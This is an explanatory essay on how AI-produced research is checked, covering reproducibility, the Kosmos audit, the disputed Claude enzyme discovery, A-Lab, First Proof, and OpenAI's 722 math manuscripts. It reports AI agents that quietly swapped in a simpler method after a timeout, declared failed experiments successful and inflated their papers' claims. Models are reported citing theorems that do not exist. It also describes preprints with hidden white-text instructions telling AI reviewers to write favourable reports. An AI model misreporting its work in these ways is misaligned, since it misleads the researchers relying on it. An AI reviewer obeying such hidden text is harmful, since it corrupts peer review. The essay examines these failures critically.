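Before running a laboratory experiment, a checker can test whether a claim matches the work meant to support it, for example by rerunning the code. This requires the code, the data and the random seed, which is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 working systems, mostly for computing research, and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether their results were new, though the people who classified the papers agreed less often about this than about the released files.

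Rerunning code can confirm that it produces the reported numbers, but the code may not do what the paper describes. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI agents take four machine-learning ideas from hypothesis towards a finished paper with little human help. In one of the three attempts that failed, the agents were supposed to combine two advanced methods for planning ahead. The training run hit a time limit with 1% of its steps complete, so the coding agent replaced the planning method with a simpler standard one. Anyone who reran this code would get the same numbers, but they would not be results for the method the agents were supposed to test.

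Reading the raw logs, the program's record of what happened during a run, would catch a substitution like this. It would also catch another failure that Trehan and Chopra saw repeatedly, in which the system reported success after an experiment had plainly failed. They traced this to the system judging its results from summary reports, which another agent had written during the experiment, instead of from the logs. The system made the results sound even better when it wrote papers, for example by calling the work "the first ever paper" in its area.

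Logs help less when an experiment is badly designed. One plan had the system learn from a fixed set of recordings, although its method has to learn by acting and seeing what happens. In another case, the agents went on to test their hypothesis even though the existing method they were comparing against had scored 95% below its published results. Such a low score makes the comparison meaningless whichever method does better, and someone who knows the field has to notice the problem.

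The fourth idea became a paper at a conference for AI-written research, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions and audited the code. Even in that project, the system did not detect that some of its output was worthless until a person stepped in. Trehan and Chopra tested only one implementation of each idea, using models from 2025, and did not measure how often each failure happened. Their cases are a useful list of mistakes to look for, but they can't show how often current systems make them.

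| Check | Problems it can catch | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Numbers that the code doesn't produce | Code for a different method from the one described |
| Tracing each statement to its source | Invented citations and misreported figures | Errors in the source, and bad inferences from good sources |
| Reading the raw logs | Failed or shortened runs that a summary calls successful | A badly designed experiment that ran as planned |
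| Repeating the experiment | Flukes and one laboratory's mistakes | A wrong interpretation that everyone shares |

### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos, the system described in Mitchener and colleagues' paper of the same name, makes the statements in its reports easy to trace to their sources. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal. It then analyses data, searches the literature and proposes hypotheses for up to 12 hours before writing three or four reports. Each statement in a report cites either a published paper or a notebook containing the code and results of an analysis.

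A statement with a citation can still be wrong, so Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The numbers of statements below are inferred from the published percentages.

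| Type of statement | Statements checked | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

The synthesis statements, in which Kosmos interpreted the data and the literature together, were accurate much less often than the rest. These statements usually offer the explanations, and they are the hardest to trace because no single notebook or paper contains them. The sample included only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The company that built Kosmos ran the audit and chose the three reports, which it describes as representative. The gap is still large, and a system could plausibly compute a correlation correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion from it.

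On average, seven of the 34 statements that the experts checked in each report were wrong, and a reader would not know which seven without checking. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At that rate, doing one analysis for each of the 55 data statements and reading one paper for each of the 28 literature statements would take about 117 hours, or roughly three working weeks. Redoing an entire Kosmos run, with about 166 analyses and 1,500 papers, would take about four months.

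An expert who reanalyses the same data can catch a mistake in the analysis, but a "supported" result could still be peculiar to those samples.

### Confirming a mechanism

A successful prediction doesn't necessarily confirm the mechanism that led to it. For centuries, many people thought that malaria came from the bad air around marshes. If so, draining the marshes should reduce malaria. It often did, because the mosquitoes that spread malaria breed in standing water.

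In 1900 the physicians Louis Sambon and George Carmichael Low tested the air separately from the mosquitoes by spending the malaria season in a hut in the marshes near Rome. They breathed the local air but stayed behind mosquito screens from dusk to dawn, and neither caught malaria. In the same year, infected mosquitoes shipped from Italy gave the disease to a volunteer in London, far from the marshes. The bad-air theory had correctly predicted the effect of drainage, but it was wrong about both of these cases.

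The same problem arose when Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of the cooled mice. It concluded that the cold makes cells recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making them from scratch. The human researchers had already reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it. Nine of the 15 chemicals that Kosmos ranked highest were also in the humans' top 15, and the changes it calculated were almost identical to theirs. This shows that Kosmos analysed the data competently. But both analyses used the same measurements from the same mice, so their agreement adds little evidence that recycling is the right mechanism.

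The measurements recorded how much of each chemical was present at one time, not how fast the cells were making it or using it up. A high level could therefore mean that the cells were making more of a chemical or using less of it. Kosmos tried to rule out new production by checking whether the nucleotides varied together with the raw materials for making them from scratch, and found no strong relationship. Mitchener and colleagues accept that this is not conclusive without measurements over time.

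Biologists could get the missing evidence by giving the mice chemically labelled raw materials and tracking where the labels go. If they found that cooled brains recycle more nucleotides, they would still have to find out whether this protects the brain or merely happens at the same time. They might do that by blocking the recycling in cooled mice and checking whether the injuries get worse. An AI system can write the whole chain of causes in one sentence, but testing each step requires a new experiment.

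### Whether earlier work contained the answer

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the system doesn't perform or analyse experiments. Google's most striking example came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London, who had already done the experiments.

The team studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. These elements build their own shell but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, and most phages can infect only a few kinds. The team wanted to know how identical elements had got into many species of bacteria. After years of work, it found that the elements can use tails from several kinds of phage, which lets them enter several kinds of bacteria.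 It had not yet published this finding when it asked the co-scientist the same question. Two days later, the system ranked the same explanation first.

New Scientist then reported that the researchers had given the system one of their own papers, from 2023, whose title already says that the elements steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from phages in the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system had put together.

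The dispute affects how impressive the co-scientist's answer is, but not whether the hypothesis is true. The system already had much of the solution and had to make one further step, but that step had taken the researchers who wrote the paper a long time.

A more serious dispute began on 23 September 2026. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

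AI agents searched for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention and covered 1.94 billion groups of proteins. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for closer study. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the most interesting find, which they call ART. In some unusually large phages, the gene for the enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

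A 2021 paper on a phage called MarsHill had already described the enzyme and, as Infobae reports, proposed that an RNA was associated with it. The paper did not mention the repeats or the partner gene.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published its findings. He had used Claude throughout, and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes with it. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures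 that seem to support his account. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and others in the field had known about the systems for years.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre says he can't show that the company used his work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he now thinks it more likely that people with prior knowledge guided the search to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work.

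Anthropic has some evidence that Claude could have noticed the repeats unaided. Infobae reports that the company gave the DNA to seven of its models and asked them to describe it, without telling them to look for repeats. When the sequence was in the prompt, the four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When it was in files that the models could analyse with software, one model's rate dropped to 32%, often because it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. But these results don't establish what led the agents to these phages. The Irish Times reports that the scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and did not publish the exact prompts. Releasing the prompts and the full transcripts would help settle how much guidance Claude had.

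Mestre's account makes it less likely that Anthropic was first. It also makes the pattern more likely to be real, since it would be a kind of replication if two groups found the same repeats independently. However, part of the evidence that phages use the repeats comes from a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA in infected bacteria. Both groups analysed data from that experiment, so their agreement on this point doesn't amount to two separate experiments.

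Nobody knows what ART does. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, biologists still have to establish whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses the RNAs that the repeats produce, and how the system helps the phage. Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that ART may be a new gene-editing mechanism, but so far the evidence is a resemblance and a few early experiments.

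### A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows how a physical test can go wrong at the last step. Its robots mix powders, heat them and take X-ray measurements of the product, which software then identifies from the measurements. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions of which materials should be stable.

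In 2024 Josh Leeman and co-authors reanalysed the published X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. In their view, the software had misidentified most of the products, and the few it had identified correctly were already known.

The most common problem was disorder. X-rays scatter off the regular arrangement of atoms in a crystal and produce a pattern of peaks. In a slowly cooled alloy of three parts copper to one part gold, each kind of atom has its own positions. If the alloy cools quickly, the atoms share those positions at random. Both versions produce the same main peaks, but the ordered one also produces some weak ones, so someone who looked only at the main peaks could easily mistake one version for the other. The predictions for A-Lab relied on the assumption that every element would have its own positions. Leeman and his co-authors found that many of the products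 were more likely to be known, disordered materials.

Repeating the synthesis would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the robots would have made the same powder and the software would have misread it again. People who knew how to read the patterns found the mistake, and they could do so only because A-Lab's developers had published the patterns. *Autonomous Research Agents* concludes that success in such a laboratory depends on reliably identifying what it has made.

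### Automated laboratories and the cost of testing

*AI for Auto-Research* reports that one AI system, The AI Scientist, writes research papers for about $15 each, and that another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. These papers are about computing, so the systems can run their experiments on the same machines. Testing a claim about a material or an animal is much slower, as the table shows. The last two figures in the table come from Bisht and colleagues.

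| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| FARS produces one paper | 2.3 hours |
| Kosmos analyses a dataset and writes its reports | Up to 12 hours |
| Claude's agents search for unusual enzymes | 21.5 hours |
| A computer estimates whether a material is stable | Hours |
| A laboratory attempts to make the material | Sometimes months |

If one attempt takes two months, a system working at the speed of FARS could write more than 600 papers in that time, though they might not contain 600 different ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, and the answers tended to converge.

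AI can also reduce testing by proposing better candidates. Anthropic had Claude design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 22% to 35% of the designs worked, depending on the setup, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory would have to test about three to five designs for each success, instead of seven to ten. These figures are Anthropic's own, and a binder that attaches to its target may still be useless as a drug.

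Some researchers hope that robots will speed up the tests themselves, and there is good evidence that they can when the task is repetitive. In 2020 a mobile robot in Liverpool did 688 chemistry experiments in eight days while searching for a better catalyst. Robots can also record failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a program trained on failed attempts to make crystals chose conditions for new attempts that worked better than those chosen by experienced chemists. According to Scripps News, Anthropic is investing in ways for AI agents to operate physical devices safely.

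Others expect testing to remain a bottleneck. Bisht and colleagues argue that tests of nature are slow and partial, and that somebody has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence. In battery research, for example, a material's measured conductivity may depend on the shape of the sample. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to handling the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Some experiments would stay slow even with perfect robots, because they depend on how fast a tumour grows or a patient recovers.

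Both sides have a point, because some experimental results are much easier to interpret than others. Testing whether a protein binds to a target is routine and usually gives a clear answer, so more robots should mean more reliable answers. When results are hard to interpret, more robots may only produce more results for people to examine. For example, A-Lab produced its 41 claims in 17 days, but outside experts were needed to discover that the materials were not new.

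Automation could also make some discoveries easier to miss. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw an electron diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which was thought to be impossible in a crystal. Many colleagues were hostile to the claim for years. He had found a new kind of solid, now called a quasicrystal, and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think that a statistical model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded his result as an error. A laboratory that automates its analysis should therefore keep the measurements its software rejects and have someone look at them.

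## Review by human experts and by AI

People found A-Lab's mistakes by reading its X-ray patterns. Scientists and mathematicians check most work the same way, by having somebody who knows the subject read it and look for errors. It is hard to tell what share of errors this catches, because nobody counts the ones that readers miss.

Researchers can test how well reviewers catch errors by deliberately adding errors to papers. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues reported an experiment in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received papers with nine major errors added to each. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, or about 29%. If three reviewers each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find about 64%, but fewer if some errors were hard for everyone to see.

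Proofs should be easier to check by reading, since every step is supposed to be on the page. AI systems have recently produced many proofs that mathematicians can use to test this.

### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They had already solved each problem in about five pages or less, and they kept the solutions encrypted for a week. They wanted problems whose answers had never appeared online, so that an AI system could not look them up.

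The organisers tried the problems on two public models, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. On the sixth problem, however, ChatGPT admitted that it couldn't find an answer, while Gemini claimed a proof that became very vague towards the end.

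Some of the wrong proofs contained mistakes that a reader could easily miss. The second problem asked for one function that works with every member of a certain family, but some answers chose a different function for each member. The eighth problem was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set it, knew that one proof must have a gap because it never explained how the choices made at different corners fitted together. After a careful reading, he found that the proof had surrounded the edges and the corners with regions that don't overlap, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner.

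The model's correct answer to the tenth problem was better than the solution by Tamara Kolda, who had set the problem, because it needed less computation. Kolda later found the answer's main idea in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.

OpenAI posted its own attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the count to at least five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). After reading the organisers' comments and other people's analysis, the company had decided that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. Staff had also helped the model by sometimes suggesting that it retry a promising strategy, asking for clearer explanations after experts had commented, and, for some problems, picking the best of several attempts.

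According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Google's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six problems, but experts disagreed about whether one of the proofs was valid. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told the magazine that models often overstate the results they cite or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. The organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

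### Thirty referees

For the next round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Four systems each tried ten new problems, producing 39 solutions because a technical fault prevented the fortieth. At least two referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors then used the referees' reports to place each solution in one of four categories, and the first two counted as a pass.

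| System | Cost of its solutions | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | $3,186 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | $4,799 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | $117 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | $1,014 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution. (Technical faults had corrupted part of Momus's run.)

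The solutions tended to give routine steps in great detail and skim over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing a paper that doesn't contain the claimed result. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT cited a theorem nearly identical to the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. A reader with limited time should therefore check the hardest step first and look up whatever it cites.

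Other errors are harder to find. In its solution to the fifth problem, ChatGPT used a result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere, which allows a few exceptions. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. Correct proofs could also be hard to check. One referee judged a solution to the sixth problem technically flawless but still found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line."

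This evidence doesn't show how often referees miss errors, because nobody has an independent record of which of the 17 passing solutions are correct. Formalising the solutions in Lean, or planting errors as Schroter did, would provide such a record.

The exercise gives a rough idea of how much time careful reading takes. The referees spent two days together at Harvard, a combined total of about 60 days of expert work for at least 78 reports. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost about $12 each.

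### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

At that rate, one person would need about 1,100 working days, or roughly five years, to write two reports on each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The estimate may well be too low, because First Proof solutions were limited to 12 pages and the organisers already had a correct proof of every result.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts contain the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

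About 42% of the main results have been formalised in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But a company representative said that about 50% of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Buzzard also found about 38 cases where the Lean code does not cover the paper's main theorem.

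The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the sign error.

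In late November, Infobae still put the number of withdrawals at three and said OpenAI had corrected other papers whose faults invalidated their conclusions. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised on the first day are 2.4% of the total, but this can't be taken as the error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, who later kept the record of checks on the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the proofs without Lean code.

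The withdrawals are weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean certificate, but more than half of the collection also lacked one. A single error caused all three withdrawals, and even if errors were equally common in both groups, that error would have had a better than even chance of turning up in a paper without Lean code. A much better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign in it.

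Experts also complained that the papers were hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the colleague would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him to review. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the citations, finding that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

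Finding the papers worth checking takes time. Buzzard looked through 30 in his own field and thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. This would help checkers, because the number of failures affects how far to trust the successes. Suppose the model correctly solved 400 of the 4,000 problems, and that for 1% of the other 3,600 it wrote a wrong proof that looked right to whoever chose what to publish. Then 36 of the 436 published results, or about 8%, would be wrong. If the model had solved the same 400 but tried only 500 problems, the same 1% would have produced one wrong result.

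One of the most striking claims was that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is now known to be true, because it follows from the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November, but OpenAI's argument for it could still contain a mistake.

### Expert ratings of hypotheses

Reviewers in the sciences often have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of such judgements so far. The researchers invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses. They extracted the puzzle behind each paper, removed any hint of the paper's own answer, and asked 26 AI systems to propose explanations. Each scientist saw five of the explanations. In all, 6,749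 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, covering how novel, feasible and likely to be true each idea was, and how willing they would be to adopt it.

When deciding which ideas they would adopt, the scientists gave more than twice as much weight to an idea's probability of being true as to its novelty or feasibility. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues treat this preference as a bias, but it may be partly reasonable, because the scientists had already studied the question. If their data supported their own hypothesis, they had good grounds for rating a similar one as likely. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, even though they rated the quality of those ideas no lower than other scientists did.

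Social scientists rated the AI's ideas as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in the other fields did. The AI systems rarely proposed that there was no effect or relationship, while human authors did so more often. A reviewer who sees only the AI's list may therefore never consider that possibility.

The ratings measure what experts expect, and nobody tested the hypotheses. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang ran two studies of ideas about language models to find out whether such ratings stay the same after someone carries out the ideas. In the first, in 2024, expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In the second, in 2025, 43 researchers each carried out an idea chosen at random from the two groups, spending more than 100 hours on it and writing a short paper.

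When other experts reviewed these papers, again without knowing the source of the ideas, the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the AI's initial lead disappeared. The study covers only 43 projects in one field, and the model that wrote the ideas is now old. But it is a good reason not to treat a high rating for an untested idea as evidence that it will work.

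### A physics paper based on an idea from GPT-5

Reviewers can also approve a paper's calculations without determining whether they answer the right question. In 2025 Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea, he said, came from GPT-5. The paper is about proposals to make quantum mechanics nonlinear, in which the equation for how a system changes would itself depend on the system's state.

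According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. A theory that respects relativity must therefore give the same result whether one moves time forward first at a place x and then at a distant place y, or the other way round. In ordinary quantum field theory this works because the operators that govern change at the two places can be applied in either order:

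H(x)H(y) = H(y)H(x).

GPT-5 suggested working out the corresponding condition for nonlinear theories. The condition has extra terms because a change at x alters the state that the equation at y depends on. Hsu's paper argues that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics violate this condition.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that the condition tests whether a theory is nonlocal, with distant places affecting each other directly, rather than whether it is nonlinear. Physicists had also known since about 1990, from work by Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski, that nonlinear theories tend to allow faster-than-light signals, so even a correct derivation might add little.

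However, the journal's referees accepted the paper, and Hsu used separate instances of AI models to check each other's steps rather than trusting the first answer. He has also acknowledged that such models make both simple and deep mistakes. The dispute seems to be less about the algebra than about what the condition means and how much of it is new. A referee can confirm every line of a derivation and still miss such a problem, particularly if the paper's framing makes the answer look relevant.

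### AI reviewers

Using AI models to check AI-written work, as Hsu did, takes far less time than finding a human referee, but until recently it didn't work very well. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reported problems to find one known error. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

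Later in 2025, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers, concentrating on objective ones such as errors in formulas and calculations. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. This result is not directly comparable with Son's, because Son's test counted only known errors, while Bianchi's experts judged each report afresh. Still, a reader can work with a tool whose reports are wrong about one time in six. The 83% doesn't measure how many errors the tool missed, so a report of no errors would be much weaker evidence that a paper is sound than a reported error would be that it is flawed.

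AI models are worse at judging whether an idea is good. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the same hypotheses that the scientists had rated. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models rated nearly every hypothesis slightly above the middle of the scale. When the researchers had a range of automatic judges pick which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel, none did much better than chance.

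A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, picking the idea that biologists thought more novel 69% of the time. Human reviewers of conference papers agreed with each other about 61% of the time, but they were judging whole papers, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. A model trained this way also learns to predict what scientists will like, including any prejudices they have.

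A reviewer may also have the same weaknesses as the author. Suppose an AI-written paper contains 100 errors, and a reviewer with independent knowledge would catch 80 of them. If the reviewer instead runs on the same model as the author, and half the errors come from something the model has learned wrongly, it will miss all 50 of those and catch 40 of the others. Running it ten more times may catch most of the remaining ten, but none of the 50.

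The same is true of scores. In a simulation of a whole research field, Bao and colleagues split each study's error into a part unique to that study and a part shared by all studies that use AI. Averaging many studies removes only the unique part. If the errors of ten reviewers have a correlation of 0.5, their average score is about as reliable as that of 1.8 independent reviewers, and adding more reviewers would never raise this number above two.

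The second round of First Proof contains a likely example. On the third problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof on two lemmas that do not appear in the works it cited. UCLA's system, which runs on the same model, relied on two very similar lemmas, also with citations that didn't support them, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. UCLA's system cost $637 to run on the problem, compared with $16 for ChatGPT. The academic teams had designed their systems to check citations.

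Using another company's model as the reviewer should help, but perhaps not very much. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company produce more similar ideas than models from different companies, possibly because companies now train their models in similar ways.

AI reviewers can also be manipulated. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found preprints containing instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable report. The instructions were in white or tiny text, which human readers wouldn't see but a model would process along with the rest of the paper.

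An overly sceptical AI review can also mislead people. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known claims in OpenAI's manuscripts, the answer was that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Readers can't check such a verdict unless the reviewer, human or AI, identifies a specific wrong step.

### Ways of releasing results

How much reviewers can find depends on what they get to see, and when. AI companies and mathematicians tried several arrangements in 2026.

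| Release | What the public got at first | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second round (June) | Problems, solutions, referees' reports and the systems' logs | At least two referees for each solution |
| Ten results from OpenAI's Astra model (August) | A 249-page manuscript and Lean code | Lean, for all ten results |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | All the manuscripts, with Lean code for many | Lean, for under half of the main results |
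| Yang–Mills proof (October) | An announcement | Lean, with a committee of physicists still to report |

Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean code for the August results contained no `sorry`, the word that stands in for a missing proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have done something similar in October and announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This seems sensible, because the other papers could have followed in smaller batches and reviewers would have known from the start which ones needed their attention most.

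The Yang–Mills proof caused a different argument. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, meaning that the equations physicists use for most of the fundamental forces have an exact mathematical meaning. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, remains open. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, led by David Gross, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

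*Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post written in response, says that outsiders could not tell exactly what OpenAI claimed to have proved. Its author was at first unsure whether the result covered all of space or only a finite region, which would make it much weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians criticised the AI companies' secrecy at a meeting at the Royal Society in London three days after the announcement. They said that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and risks creating an illusion of progress.

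The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the formal statement in Lean matched the problem, and they published the code, about a million lines long. They said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which was still unpublished when Mint reported their verdict. Nobody had explained why it had not been published.

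This is a reasonable way to divide the work, since physicists can judge what a statement means and Lean can check the steps. Now that the code is public, other people can repeat both checks, though they may have to read many more definitions than the Riemann Hypothesis required. It is less clear why they had to wait, since OpenAI had finished formalising the proof on 16 October, ten days before the announcement, and could have published the code on the day of the announcement. The committee could then have checked the statement at the same time as everyone else.

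The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) called for the immediate release of the details. OpenAI had announced this independent panel of mathematicians in September, after 25 Fields Medal winners criticised how AI companies were treating mathematics. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the group helps review and publicise new results but has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues them.

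On 29 September AGMAI recommended that AI companies be more open when they release results, including about the model they used. A week later OpenAI consulted the group about the 722 manuscripts, which the group did not endorse. The company published summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on how many problems it had tried. It did not publish the prompts or name the model. AGMAI can recommend that a company release such details, but the company decides whether to do so.

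## Verified results that nobody understands

The physicists who approved OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof relied on the proof checker Lean to verify its steps. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s, beginning with the four-colour theorem, about whether people can come to know a theorem by relying on a computer.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered the smallest such map. It can't contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, they could shrink that region to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the region back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, which leaves one for it.

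Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colors, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of them. They then ruled out every arrangement on the list with long arguments that took about 1,200 hours of computer time and that nobody could repeat by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and confirm each step. The computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem wasn't, so he concluded that the theorem rests partly on an experiment, in which somebody ran a program and got a positive result. He imagined Martian mathematicians who can at first follow the proofs of a genius called Simon. Later his arguments become too long for anyone else to follow, and they begin to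 accept theorems because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although he accepted that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

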